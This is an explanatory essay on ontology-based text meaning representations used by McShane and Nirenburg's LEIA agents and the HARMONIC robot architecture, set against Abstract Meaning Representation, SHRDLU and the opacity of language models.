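# Symbolic, ontology-based meaning representations as a transparent alternative to language models in AI agents

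## What a symbolic meaning representation is and why language models are called opaque

A symbolic meaning representation is a data structure that records the meaning of a piece of language. It consists of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, joined by named relations. A program can search it, compare it with other structures and draw inferences from it. A person can also read it, which is the main reason some artificial intelligence researchers want agents (programs or robots that take in information and act on it) to use such structures instead of relying on a language model. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Language models handle far more of ordinary language than any hand-built system, but what they have learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as statements.

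Researchers have responded in roughly three ways. Some build a symbolic core and use learned components only for peripheral jobs, such as recognising speech. Others use learned models throughout and study them afterwards. A third group has a learned model translate language into symbolic structures, which conventional programs then process.

### One sentence and its representation

McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, works through the sentence "A brown squirrel is eating a nut". Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg, with colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, build what they call language-endowed intelligent agents, or LEIAs. A LEIA turns the sentence into a text meaning representation (TMR), which looks like this with one statement to a row:

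| Instance | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| INGEST-1 | AGENT | SQUIRREL-1 |
| INGEST-1 | THEME | NUT-FOODSTUFF-1 |
| INGEST-1 | TIME | find-anchor-time |
| SQUIRREL-1 | COLOR | BROWN |

INGEST, SQUIRREL and NUT-FOODSTUFF are concepts, meaning kinds of event or object. The number marks an instance, so SQUIRREL-1 is one particular squirrel and a second squirrel would be SQUIRREL-2. (Some publications put a dot before the number, as in ENGINE.1.) AGENT is whoever does the eating and THEME is what gets eaten. The entry find-anchor-time names a routine that the AI agent has yet to run to work out when the eating takes place.

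The agent builds this representation using two stores of knowledge. One is the lexicon, which links each sense of a word or phrase to concepts. It has three senses of "eat". The agent rules out two that belong to the idiom "eat away at" because the sentence doesn't contain "away at". The remaining sense maps to INGEST, with the subject of the sentence as AGENT and the object as THEME.

The other store is the ontology, a formal model of the kinds of things in the world and how they relate. In it, the AGENT of INGEST is normally an ANIMAL and the THEME is normally FOOD, BEVERAGE or INGESTIBLE-MEDICATION. The lexicon has three senses of "nut", a foodstuff, a crazy person and a machine part, and only the foodstuff fits as the THEME of INGEST. A person can open the entry for INGEST to see why the AI agent chose that sense for what the squirrel was eating.

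### Why INGEST is not the word "ingest"

The capitals invite a misreading, since the concept names look like English. McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022), in *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, insist that a concept means only what its recorded properties and values make it mean. Each value also carries a "facet", a marker of how strictly the value holds. *The Static Knowledge Sources*, a chapter of Nirenburg and Victor Raskin's book *Ontological Semantics* (2004), illustrates this with the concept PAY:

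| Property of PAY | Most expected value | Normal limit | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | (none) | HUMAN | ORGANIZATION |
| THEME | MONEY | COMMODITY | EVENT |

A program that interprets a sentence tries the most expected value first, then the normal limit, then the outer limit. "John paid Bill ten dollars" matches the most expected value. If John repays Bill's hospitality by giving a lecture, the match succeeds only at the outer limit, where an EVENT can serve as payment.

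If a programmer renamed PAY to C-4711 throughout the system, the agent would behave exactly as before, but people would find its representations harder to read. More importantly, a reader who sees PAY draws on everything they know about paying, such as that it can be late or that a bribe is a sort of payment, while the agent can use only what somebody has entered. The readability of a TMR therefore depends partly on English names that don't affect the agent's behavior.

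The values that define a concept are mostly other concepts, so the definitions risk being circular. Nirenburg and Raskin end the chain of definitions at the properties, which they treat as primitive. In Mikrokosmos, an earlier implementation, about 300 properties helped to define about 6,000 concepts. The LEIA ontology has about 9,000 concepts, and McShane and colleagues report an average of 15 properties for each. The lexicon has around 30,000 entries. *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* (2022), from the same research programme, calls this coverage far from comprehensive.

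People write all these entries and have a lot of freedom in how they do it. They can divide VEHICLE into land, water and air vehicles, or by what propels them, or by what they carry, and they have to decide whether a toy gun is a gun. *The Static Knowledge Sources* raises such questions, but it treats most choices of hierarchy as a matter of convenience and considers coverage and the right level of detail much more important.

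### Abstract Meaning Representation

Not every symbolic representation has an ontology behind it. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a widely used format that does without one. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, designed it so that people could write down the meanings of thousands of English sentences, and so that others could train statistical programs on the result. By their conventions the squirrel sentence comes out roughly as follows:

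```
(e / eat-01
   :arg0 (s / squirrel
      :mod (b / brown))
   :arg1 (n / nut))
```

The single letters name instances, much as the numbers do in a TMR. The number in "eat-01" identifies one sense of the verb, as *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) explains. Most of the senses come from PropBank, a catalogue of English predicates that gives each sense its own numbered slots. For "eat-01", arg0 is the eater and arg1 is the thing eaten. *Widely Interpretable Semantic Representation* (2023) counts 9,090 senses in AMR 3.0, a 2020 release of the annotated sentences, and traces 94% of them to PropBank.

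AMR doesn't give ordinary nouns sense numbers. The label "nut" is the English word, so the graph doesn't show whether the squirrel has a hazelnut or a piece of hardware. The format also has no rule that limits the eaters in "eat-01" to animals. A program could get such knowledge from somewhere else, but AMR itself contains no model of the world to check an interpretation against. Banarescu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AMR is "heavily biased towards English", omits tense and has no universal quantifier (the "every" of logic). The graph for "The boy wants to go" gives the wanting and the going the same status, although the boy may never go.

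In exchange, AMR is faster to annotate. Annotators needed 7 to 10 minutes for a full sentence, without first having to define concepts such as "vehicle". Their agreement was decent but imperfect. On a scale where 1 means identical graphs, four experts averaged 0.83 against a jointly agreed version for news text and 0.79 for web text, while newly trained annotators scored 0.71 against each other. By 2023 the English collection had passed 60,000 sentences, according to *Meaning Representations for Natural Languages Tutorial Part 2A* (Bonn, Flanigan and colleagues, 2023). A collection of that size is large enough to train a parser, a model that translates new sentences into AMR automatically.

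### What a language model holds instead

A language model has no entries of either kind. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these lists and mix in information from the surrounding tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic.

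The parameters start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the actual token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good.

A trained language model given the words "A brown squirrel is eating a" will rate "nut" as a far more likely next word than "bolt", so it seems to have learned something about what squirrels eat. But no single parameter holds that fact. The parameters that make "nut" likely here are also used to process sentences about tax law, and changing any one of them usually changes very little. The designers didn't assign meanings to the parameters, so there is no key to look them up in.

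If asked in English whether squirrels eat bolts, the model will probably answer correctly. But that answer is another output of the same arithmetic and may not reveal what made "nut" probable. Researchers can recover parts of a model's internal structure, but their findings have to be tested, whereas an ontology's entries can be read directly.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

Critics call language models opaque because reading a model's parameters doesn't help people understand it, even when the parameters are public and anyone can download and print them. The word "transparent" is therefore ambiguous in this debate, and can refer to at least three properties of a system.

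A system is *inspectable* if its parts have stated meanings and a person can examine them. Its record of an action is *faithful* if it gives the actual causes of the action. An explanation is *intelligible* if the person who needs it can understand it. It is easy to have one of these properties without the others. A log of every multiplication inside a language model would be faithful but unintelligible to nearly everyone. An explanation that a system produces after acting may be intelligible but false. A robot may have an ontology that anyone can inspect, yet break a vase because of a movement produced by a separate controller that doesn't use the ontology.

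One of McShane's examples shows how the three can be hard to tell apart. In Maryland Virtual Patient, a prototype for training doctors, LEIAs play the patients. A doctor suggests a procedure called an EGD, and the patient does not know the word. The display shows the patient recording EGD as a kind of DIAGNOSTIC-PROCEDURE and noting that it needs to ask about RISK and PAIN. After the doctor answers, the patient stores a risk of 0 and a pain of 0.1 and agrees to the procedure.

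The display is intelligible to any reader. But McShane points out that the English lines are there for demonstration and that the agent itself works in the formal language of the ontology. Developers can inspect the formal entries underneath. The display is faithful only if the decision to agree was based on those two stored values and on nothing the display leaves out. The design gives good reason to expect this, because what the patient learns feeds its decision function, but confirming it requires checking the program.

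### From SHRDLU to language models

The early landmark is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) presents it as a program that carries out commands in English, answers questions and can discuss its own plans and actions. Its world was a simulated table with toy blocks and a robot arm. It stored a description of that world in symbolic statements such as (SUPPORT B1 B2), and it acted by setting goals that called further goals.

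*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes how a program uses its goals to explain its actions. If the program has to grasp block B1 while it is holding B2, the goal of grasping B1 calls the goal of getting rid of B2, which calls the goal of putting B2 on the table. When asked why it put B2 on the table, the program goes up one step and answers that it did so to get rid of B2. Each further "why" takes it up another step, and in the sample dialogue it finally replies that the user had asked for it. These explanations are faithful in a strict sense because the program takes them from the same goals that drove its arm.

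SHRDLU also shows that a symbolic system is not automatically inspectable, even by itself. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, and when told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. Winograd explains that the program could not examine the procedures that determined what it could do. It could answer questions about the facts and goals it stored, but not about know-how stored as code. Winograd deliberately chose a small block world, "a tiny bit of the world", so that he could give the program deep knowledge of it.

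Roger Schank at Yale wanted a representation that would work for any topic. In *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975), he argued that memory must store each meaning in one canonical form, however a speaker phrased it, and that this form cannot be made of words, because words are ambiguous and overlap in meaning. His theory built events from only twelve primitive acts. "Buy", for instance, becomes two transfers of possession, each causing the other. This reduced the number of inference rules needed, because a rule attached to a primitive act covers every verb whose meaning includes that act. Winograd fundamentally disagreed. He held that no set of pure elements underlies meaning and that a concept gets its meaning from its connections with all other concepts.

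Schank's INGEST, one of his twelve primitive acts, is a different concept from the INGEST in McShane's example. Schank's covered eating, breathing air and smoking a cigarette, whereas McShane's normally applies to food, drink or medicine.

Like Schank, Nirenburg and Raskin kept words out of their meaning representations, but they did not share his aim of using few primitives. They accepted thousands of concepts if that made representations simpler and clearer. In a 2005 review of their book, *Ontological Semantics*, Sowa called the work a valuable engineering contribution and described a TMR as essentially a network of frames, which are named bundles of properties and values. TMRs are promoted as readable by people, but Sowa complained that the book nowhere gives a full grammar or table of what a well-formed TMR may contain, so readers had to infer some of it from examples.

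By then most of the field had moved to statistical methods. Large collections of text had become available in the 1990s, and building knowledge by hand looked slow and expensive. McShane quotes Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who had advocated the change, as explaining that people thought it better to do something simple than nothing at all. McShane, who argues for the symbolic side, replies that statistical methods often just moved the labour from writing ontologies to annotating text. AMR supports this to some extent, since annotating 60,000 sentences at 7 to 10 minutes each takes 7,000 to 10,000 hours.

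Language models weakened that reply. Their basic training needs hardly any annotation, because the next word in any text serves as the right answer, and people supply examples and ratings mainly in the later stages. McShane also doubted in 2017 that methods of this general kind, which manipulate strings of text without a store of knowledge, could ever reach real understanding. Judged by behaviour, that doubt has held up poorly, since today's models routinely handle the sort of case McShane thought would need an ontology, such as telling when "kick the bucket" involves an actual bucket, or what a surgeon who shouts "Scalpel!" wants. Language models have done much less to answer McShane's other objection, that the statistical approach does not compute and record meaning. They interpret "kick the bucket" correctly but leave no record that a person could read to see how they did it.

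## The case for a symbolic core: how an agent turns a sentence into a readable structure

Nirenburg, McShane and their colleague Jesse English argue that an agent people depend on must keep such a record and act on it. A mechanic or doctor who works alongside an AI agent needs to know why it did something. On their view, the agent can explain this only if it chose the action by reasoning over interpreted knowledge, which is expressed in the vocabulary of its ontology instead of as strings of words. Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025) go further in *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, writing that only agents of this kind are fit for truly critical uses in defence, health and finance.

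LEIAs began as mostly rule-based systems, but the group moved to a hybrid design that includes learned models after language models improved sharply. As of 2025, a LEIA used a language model to choose the best wording for something it had already decided to say, and to filter the text from which it learned new words. Nirenburg and colleagues think a language model is suited to choosing wording because the task requires mastery of the surface of language but no decisions about content.

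*Agents in the Long Game of AI* (McShane, Nirenburg and English, 2024) describes this as the opposite of the usual hybrid. Most projects start from a trained model and add some knowledge to improve it. McShane, Nirenburg and English start from a cognitive architecture, the software in which an agent perceives, reasons and decides, and then add trained components where they see a good use for them. Their architecture, OntoAgent, also does the reasoning in HARMONIC, a robot architecture that confines language models to particular modules so that the robot stays explainable (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024, *HARMONIC*). *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026), the newest statement of the position, argues that the cognitive architecture should keep "primary authority for reasoning".

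Separating the components that need explaining from those that don't is harder than it sounds. If a trained vision model mistakes a valve for a thermostat, the symbolic core receives a readable but false statement, and the cause of the mistake lies in a component that supposedly needed no explanation.

McShane and colleagues also make an engineering argument that narrow language systems don't add up to a general one, just as no number of tents and log cabins adds up to a skyscraper. One flight-booking system, for instance, treated "Show Flight" as a basic type of utterance. This combines the act of requesting with the thing requested, so nothing in it carries over to a system that books hotels. As a criticism of language models, the argument is now weak, since they move between subjects more easily than any hand-built system. It still makes sense as advice for people who build symbolic systems,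 and it explains why LEIAs represent even simple exchanges in such general terms.

### From the sentence to SURGERY-1

McShane and colleagues illustrate the process with the sentence "Yesterday Dr. Jones performed surgery on Mary Smith". The agent receives the sentence as text; a separate program transcribes any speech first, as Reuver notes in a review of McShane and Nirenburg's 2021 book about LEIAs.

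*Decision-Making During Language Understanding by Intelligent Agents* (McShane and Nirenburg, around 2015) describes the stages below. The paper was partly a plan for a system still being built. The group had already evaluated its engines for basic semantic analysis and a few other tasks, but the module that connects phrases to the agent's memory was still at an early stage of development.

The agent first compares the input with a store of phrases and their meanings. The simulated patients in Maryland Virtual Patient, a training system for doctors, recognise "How are you feeling?" this way, with no further analysis. The store would not contain the sentence about Dr. Jones, so the agent analyses its grammar. In the 2015 design it uses Stanford CoreNLP, a toolkit that splits text into words, labels their parts of speech, identifies names and works out the sentence's grammatical structure.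 CoreNLP's developers trained much of it on annotated text, so the symbolic core took its input from learned components well before large language models existed.

Next the agent looks up the lexicon. Each entry has a syntactic zone, which describes a pattern of words, and a semantic zone, which gives the meaning of that pattern. The entry that matters here covers a whole phrase:

| Syntactic zone | Semantic zone |
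|---|---|
| subject | AGENT of SURGERY |
| "perform surgery on" | SURGERY |
| object | THEME of SURGERY |

The entry treats the three words as a unit, so the agent doesn't have to work out separately whether "perform" is meant as in "perform a song." The subject and object can be any noun phrase, however long.

The ontology then supplies expectations about SURGERY. Its frame (the bundle of properties that defines a concept) includes the following, with the same three degrees of strictness as the earlier example of PAY:

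| Property of SURGERY | Most expected value | Normal limit | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | SURGEON | PHYSICIAN | HUMAN |
| BENEFICIARY | MEDICAL-PATIENT | ANIMAL | (none) |
| INSTRUMENT | (none) | SCALPEL, SCISSORS, FORCEPS and others | (none) |
| CAUSED-BY | (none) | MEDICAL-DISEASE, INJURY | (none) |

Another property, IS-A, places SURGERY under MEDICAL-EVENT. From the sentence alone, the agent can tell only that Dr. Jones is a HUMAN with the title "Dr.", which a historian could also have, so the match meets only the loosest acceptable constraint. If the agent's memory already lists Jones as a surgeon, the match is the best possible.

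The frame matters more when the wording is ambiguous. In "The surgeon just started the operation", the word "operation" could mean SURGERY or MILITARY-OPERATION. A surgeon is the most expected AGENT of SURGERY, so the agent prefers that sense. This is only a preference, and it would lead the agent to the wrong sense if the sentence described an army surgeon leading a raid and nothing else in the context pointed to the raid.

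For the sentence about Dr. Jones, the result is this TMR:

| Instance | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SURGERY-1 | AGENT | HUMAN-1 |
| SURGERY-1 | THEME | HUMAN-2 |
| SURGERY-1 | TIME | find-anchor-time, minus 1 DAY |
| HUMAN-1 | HAS-TITLE | Dr. |
| HUMAN-1 | HAS-SURNAME | Jones |
| HUMAN-2 | HAS-PERSONAL-NAME | Mary |
| HUMAN-2 | HAS-SURNAME | Smith |

The TIME entry is the meaning of "yesterday". It calls a routine that looks for the date of the statement and counts back one day. "Dr. Jones operated on Mary Smith yesterday" should produce the same TMR, because one purpose of the format is to reduce paraphrases to a single structure. A program that searches the agent's memory for operations then has to look for only one structure.

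The frame and the TMR are slightly inconsistent. In the published frame, the patient is the BENEFICIARY and is expected to be an ANIMAL, but in the lexicon entry and the TMR, Mary Smith is the THEME. Unless the full frame also constrains THEME, the agent can't check what undergoes the surgery and would accept "Dr. Jones performed surgery on the budget" as a medical event. This may only be a slip in a simplified illustration, but people who write thousands of entries by hand will make such slips. They are also easy to find here, since anyone can compare the frame with the TMR.

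TMRs include extra information for this kind of checking. In the TMR for "Dr. Jones diagnosed the patient", McShane and Nirenburg label each instance with the words it came from (such as "diagnosed") and the lexicon entry the agent used (such as "diagnosed-v1"). A developer who finds a wrong concept in a TMR can therefore go straight to its lexicon entry and correct it.

### Which Mary Smith?

The TMR records that a person named Mary Smith had surgery, but the agent may know two people of that name, or none. To use this information, the agent must link HUMAN-2 to a particular person in its memory or add a new one. McShane and Nirenburg spread this process, called reference resolution, over several stages, because some references are easy to resolve early and resolving them makes the later stages easier.

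In "The train raced toward the station then it suddenly stopped", "it stopped" is hard to interpret alone because trains, people and music can all stop, in different senses. If the agent first uses the grammar to link "it" to the train, it only has to interpret "the train stopped". The agent can also restore missing words at this point. In "They attempted to win the tournament but couldn't", it adds "win the tournament" after "couldn't" before analysing the meaning. The agent needs the lexicon to detect other gaps. For example, one sense of "start" applies when the object is a thing rather than an event, as in "She started the book". The entry for that sense includes an instruction to look for an unstated event, such as reading or writing.

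The hardest cases need the ontology. In "He began operating on the patient at 7 a.m.", "he" may refer to any of several men mentioned earlier. The agent has already interpreted "operating" as SURGERY, whose AGENT is typically a SURGEON, so it looks in memory for a man whose SOCIAL-ROLE is SURGEON. A person can follow each step and disagree with any of them.

McShane and colleagues also give the example "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken". The speaker says "the filter" although nobody has mentioned one before. The ontology records that pools have filters as parts, which explains the definite article. In 2022 they argued that examples of pools and filters would not help machine learning interpret "the icing" on a cake, even though the relation is the same. Language models now handle both easily. The ontology's advantage is that people can inspect the relation, HAS-AS-PART,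 but the agent can explain "the icing" only if somebody has entered the fact that cakes have icing or the agent has learned it.

### Questions, answers and indirect requests

Much of what people say to an agent is a question or a request. Older dialogue systems often handled these by attaching a label to the utterance, such as WH-QUESTION for questions that begin with "who" or "what". McShane and colleagues object that the label doesn't record what the speaker asked. It also doesn't cover "You said somebody had to come; tell me who", which asks a "who" question in another form.

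LEIAs treat asking, answering and apologising as ordinary events in the ontology, next to eating and surgery. The reason is that speech and other actions mix freely. People answer questions with a shrug, and they may answer a punch with a shout. The TMR for "Did you eat a cookie?" looks like this:

```
REQUEST-INFO-YN-1
   AGENT         HUMAN-1
   BENEFICIARY   HUMAN-2
   THEME         MODALITY-1.value
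MODALITY-1
   TYPE          epistemic
   SCOPE         INGEST-1
INGEST-1
   AGENT         HUMAN-2
   THEME         COOKIE-1
   TIME          before find-anchor-time
```

Epistemic modality is the degree to which something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. MODALITY-1 applies to the eating of the cookie and has no value yet. HUMAN-1 wants to know this value, so it appears as the THEME of the question.

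If HUMAN-2 then says "Yes", the agent has to choose among several senses of "yes" in the lexicon. It uses a property called HAPPENS-NEXT, which in the frame for REQUEST-INFO-YN gives a reply to a yes/no question as the most expected next event. The agent therefore prefers any interpretation of the next input that counts as such a reply. The matching sense of "yes" sets the missing value to 1 and points back to INGEST-1, so the agent stores a full statement that HUMAN-2 ate the cookie. A nod would have the same effect, through a separate store that links images to concepts.

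The ontology stores each of these expectations at the most general level where it holds. After any communicative act, the other person will probably say something, but may also act or just listen. For requests for information, the ontology removes the option of just listening, because silence after a question would be odd. McShane and colleagues call these small pieces of knowledge "scriptlets". Unlike a full script (a stored description of how a whole task goes), the agent can use a scriptlet without knowing which task is under way. This helps when people cook dinner, discuss a new lawn mower and train the dog all at once, because a question calls for an answer whichever task it belongs to.

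Indirect requests also rely on the lexicon. "I would really appreciate it if you would make dinner" looks like a statement about the speaker's feelings, but *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* gives a lexicon entry that maps the whole pattern to REQUEST-ACTION. "You" becomes the BENEFICIARY and making dinner the THEME, while words such as "would", "it" and "if" are marked as having no separate meaning. The entry also sets POLITENESS to 1 and REFUSAL-OPPORTUNITY, which is how much room the speaker leaves the listener to refuse, to 0.5. Both values are 0.8 for "Could you please" and 0 for an order that ends in "dammit". The paper acknowledges that the exact numbers are debatable.

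This works for conventional phrases that somebody has entered in the lexicon, which has dozens for requests alone. A remark such as "It's cold in here", from someone who wants the window shut, follows no such pattern, and McShane and Nirenburg's 2015 design had only narrow solutions for such remarks. For example, if a trainee doctor mentioned a symptom in a sentence that the virtual patient couldn't recognise as a question, the patient answered as if the trainee had asked about the symptom. That guess is sensible in a medical interview but would be poor in almost any other setting.

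### Confidence, and when a partial understanding is enough

A LEIA can act without understanding everything. It needs an interpretation that is "actionable", which McShane and Nirenburg, in *Linguistics for the Age of AI*, define as deep, precise and confident enough to support reasoning about action. In Maryland Virtual Patient, a trainee may talk at length, but the patient only looks for a question to answer or a recommendation to respond to, and can ignore the rest once it has found one. The designers defend this as realistic as well as practical, since few real patients take in every side effect a doctor lists.

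The agent scores its confidence in each TMR to judge whether it has understood enough. The score reflects how far the stored expectations led to a single analysis, so leftover ambiguity lowers it. The final score combines the agent's confidence in each decision, including each choice of word sense and each resolved reference. If the score passes a threshold, the agent acts. More recent LEIAs also take into account how vague or incomplete the input was. Nirenburg and colleagues add that an agent can skip a factor that would take too long to compute and accept lower confidence in the result.

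Below the threshold, the agent has several ways to recover:

- It can ask the speaker what they meant.
- It can cut the sentence down, by removing relative clauses and other modifiers, and analyse what remains.
- If an unknown word caused the trouble, it can try to learn the word.
- It can say nothing and hope that the speaker's next remark clears things up.

Shortening the sentence is risky. An agent that drops the relative clause from "Give her the tablets that don't contain aspirin" may well hand over aspirin while assigning high confidence to its short TMR. McShane and Nirenburg therefore let the agent rule out this method when the stakes are high.

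A more basic problem is that the score can be high when the analysis is wrong. The 2015 paper gives no formula for it, but judging by the description above, it measures how well the input fits the agent's lexicon and ontology. Suppose the lexicon has only the military sense of "operation", and the ontology allows any HUMAN to carry out a MILITARY-OPERATION. "The surgeon just started the operation" would then have exactly one analysis, and the agent would be confident that the surgeon had started a military operation. Adding the medical sense would make the word ambiguous, which could lower the agent's confidence even as its understanding improved. The score therefore mainly reflects ambiguities that the agent can detect, and a gap in its knowledge can hide one.

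Someone has to decide for each application how confident the agent must be in its interpretation, because a misunderstanding does little harm in a practice interview but a misunderstood instruction in an operating theatre may do a lot. People can at least read the interpretation the agent accepted.

An agent that understands a request may still be unable to carry it out. Oruganti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that helps a ship's mechanic named Daniel, who asks it for a new thermostat. In the TMR of his request, "new" becomes an AGE between 0.0001 and 0.1. The robot understands the sentence, but its plan for fetching things requires features of the thermostat that it doesn't know, so it asks Daniel for them. Before issuing any command, the robot also confirms that the action is physically feasible and can start immediately, a check the paper calls "actionability."

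### From meaning back to English

When a LEIA speaks, it runs much of this process in reverse. It starts with a TMR of the meaning to be expressed and uses the same lexicon to find words for it. *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* works through an example in which the agent reports that a man attached a painting to a wall. The event is FASTEN-18, with HUMAN-104 as AGENT, PICTURE-7 as THEME and WALL-40 as DESTINATION. The agent gets HUMAN-104's name, Tom, from its memory.

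The agent collects every lexicon entry whose meaning is a kind of FASTEN and compares each with the TMR:

| Verb | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| fix, attach, fasten, secure | kept | they take a person, a physical object and a destination |
| affix | kept | same requirements |
| moor | rejected | its THEME has to be a vehicle on water |
| skewer | rejected | it needs a SKEWER as INSTRUMENT, and the TMR has none |

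The agent chooses nouns in the same way, keeping "painting" and "picture". It rejects "landscape" because nothing in the TMR indicates that the picture shows countryside, and it rejects "graffiti" for similar reasons. The agent then drops entries whose grammar doesn't fit, such as the "walk" of "I am walking the dog" when there is no dog. It chooses "a" or "the" depending on whether the listener already knows the object. Finally, SimpleNLG, a software package for producing grammatical sentences, puts the words in order and inflects them. This produces candidates such as "Tom secured a painting to the wall" and "Tom attached a picture to the wall".

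In 2022 the group hoped to use a model like GPT-3 to choose among the candidates but found no ready-made tool for this. By 2025 it was using a language model to make the choice. In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this choice as a "semantically vacuous task" because every candidate is already correct in meaning and suitable for the situation.

Their ship robot shows what this is supposed to guarantee. When Daniel reports that the engine is overheating, the robot searches its ontology for causes and builds a representation with two alternatives, an obstructed pipe and a thermostat whose STATE-OF-REPAIR is below 0.7. Each has an epistemic value of 0.5 because the robot has no evidence yet that favours either. If it then told Daniel that the thermostat was probably broken, anyone could see that the sentence went beyond the representation. A language model that composes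 its own reply would provide no separate statement of the intended content to compare the sentence with.

Whether the choice of wording is vacuous depends on which candidates the earlier steps let through. In 2022 the group wanted help with pronouns and verb tenses, among other things, and these can change what a listener understands. If two men are in the room, "he" and "Dr. Jones" aren't interchangeable, even when the agent means the same person by both. The design limits the harm, because the language model can't add a claim that appears in none of the candidates. Developers can also log the candidates and the one the model picked, though they may not learn why it picked that one.

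The content of the TMR also shapes the tone. An agent making a request can set its politeness on the same POLITENESS scale it applies to other people's requests. A virtual patient returning to the same doctor says it is feeling "better" because it remembers the first visit. In another HARMONIC demonstration, a ground robot finds a lost set of keys and reports this in one form to a drone and in another to the human who lost them.

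Generation was at an early stage in 2022, and the group's test made the task somewhat easier than it is in practice. Few LEIAs had enough content to express, so the researchers took TMRs that the agent had produced by reading sentences, removed the notes on which words they came from, and had the agent turn them back into English. These TMRs still contained hints about wording, such as WAITER if the original sentence mentioned a waiter. In a working application, the agent may have only HUMAN-2002 and must decide whether to say "the waiter", "my neighbour" or "Bruce".

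### How much the agent has to work with

Oruganti and colleagues reported in 2024 that the ontology had 9,000 concepts and the lexicon described about 25,000 senses of English words and phrases. The 2022 paper on language generation gave the same number of concepts but around 30,000 lexicon entries. The lexicon may not have shrunk, since both of its figures are round and the two papers may have counted different things. The figures don't suggest rapid growth, and the 2025 paper on HARMONIC gives no new total.

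The lexicon covers fewer than 25,000 words, because that figure counts senses and many words have several. But one entry, such as "perform surgery on", can cover an unlimited number of sentences. The ontology is mostly general knowledge, and only a few domains have detailed scripts. If a doctor says "I think you have achalasia" and the lexicon lacks the word "achalasia", the agent can infer from the rest of the sentence that it is probably a kind of DISEASE, but not how it differs from other diseases.

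Oruganti and colleagues say the core limitation of their approach is the need to enlarge its knowledge resources. They say they chose to take on the work of acquiring knowledge for each domain in order to build robots whose intentions people can see.

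## What can be inspected when the agent sees, plans and acts

A robot has to see and move as well as talk, and some of those steps are much easier for people to read than others. Oruganti and colleagues describe the ship repair job with the mechanic Daniel in enough detail to follow it from his first sentence to the robot's last movement. They ran it with a ground vehicle on a simulated ship and again with a real robot arm on a tabletop.

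### The two layers of HARMONIC

HARMONIC divides a robot's software into a strategic layer and a tactical layer. The strategic layer, OntoAgent, interprets what the robot hears and sees, sets goals and makes plans. The tactical layer moves the robot and handles reflexes such as avoiding collisions. Each layer runs at its own speed, so the robot can dodge a person while OntoAgent is still interpreting a sentence.

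OntoAgent and the tactical layer communicate through a narrow interface. OntoAgent sends down short commands such as SEARCH(stores-zone, thermostat), and the tactical layer sends up packages of sensor data. Other software can replace OntoAgent if it handles the same data and commands, which allowed Oruganti and colleagues to try six language models on the same task.

The tactical layer runs on a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that a program runs repeatedly in a fixed order. In the design that Oruganti and colleagues described in 2025, collisions take priority, followed by the robot's own needs and then OntoAgent's commands. If none of these applies, the tree falls back on behaviours such as random exploration.

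During a run, people can watch four inspection panels. Three show the conversation, the agenda of goals and plans, and an English transcript of the robot's reasoning. The fourth shows vision meaning representations (VMRs), which describe what the robot sees in the same vocabulary as a text meaning representation (TMR).

### From an overheating engine to two possible causes

On their project page, Oruganti and colleagues give Daniel's opening words as "The engine is overheating". OntoAgent turns them into this TMR:

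```
DESCRIBE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM.1
   AGENT         HUMAN.1
   BENEFICIARY   LEIA.1
   THEME         OVERHEAT.1
OVERHEAT.1
   THEME         ENGINE.1
ENGINE.1
   COREFER       ENGINE.1 (the engine in the room)
```

HUMAN.1 is Daniel and LEIA.1 is the robot. The last line links the engine in the sentence to an engine the robot already has on record. The scene has only one engine, so the link is trivial here, but on a ship with two, an inspector would want to check that line first.

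OntoAgent treats overheating as a symptom of a malfunction and infers that the team wants to fix it. Its knowledge of its own role adds that a repair requires a diagnosis and that an assistant helps with diagnosis. It therefore puts a diagnostic goal on its agenda, where an observer can see it. Goals in the ontology point to scripts that could achieve them. This goal points to only one, so OntoAgent has no choice to make and creates a plan from it:

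```
Plan.1
   HYPOTHESIZE-MECHANICAL-PROBLEM-CAUSE.1
      AGENT         LEIA.1
      BENEFICIARY   HUMAN.1
      THEME         OVERHEAT.1
      action:       search ontology for causes; report
```

The plan is easy to read, but its last line only names a procedure. It doesn't show, for example, how far the search follows causal links or whether it ranks what it finds. Finding that out requires reading the program, as with the know-how that SHRDLU stored as code.

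The search finds two possible causes. Before choosing any words, OntoAgent writes down what it is going to tell Daniel, in what Oruganti and colleagues call a generated meaning representation. It joins two hypotheses as alternatives:

| Hypothesis | Content | Epistemic value |
|---|---|---|
| OBSTRUCT.1 | something blocks a PIPE | 0.5 |
| STATE-OF-REPAIR.1 | the THERMOSTAT scores under 0.7 | 0.5 |

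PIPE and THERMOSTAT have no numbers because they are concepts, not instances. The robot suspects that some pipe has a blockage, but it has no particular pipe in mind.

An inspector can trace both causes to entries in the ontology and can also notice what is missing. Low coolant, for instance, is a common cause of overheating that the search didn't return. A language model's list of causes might have the same gap, but with an ontology, a developer can look up what is recorded about overheating and add the missing cause.

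The two values of 0.5 are harder to interpret. There is no evidence yet for either cause, so someone who sees 0.5 in a panel can't tell whether it is a probability split evenly between the two causes or a fixed value meaning "unknown". If there were a third cause, an even split would give each cause one third, while a fixed value would stay at 0.5.

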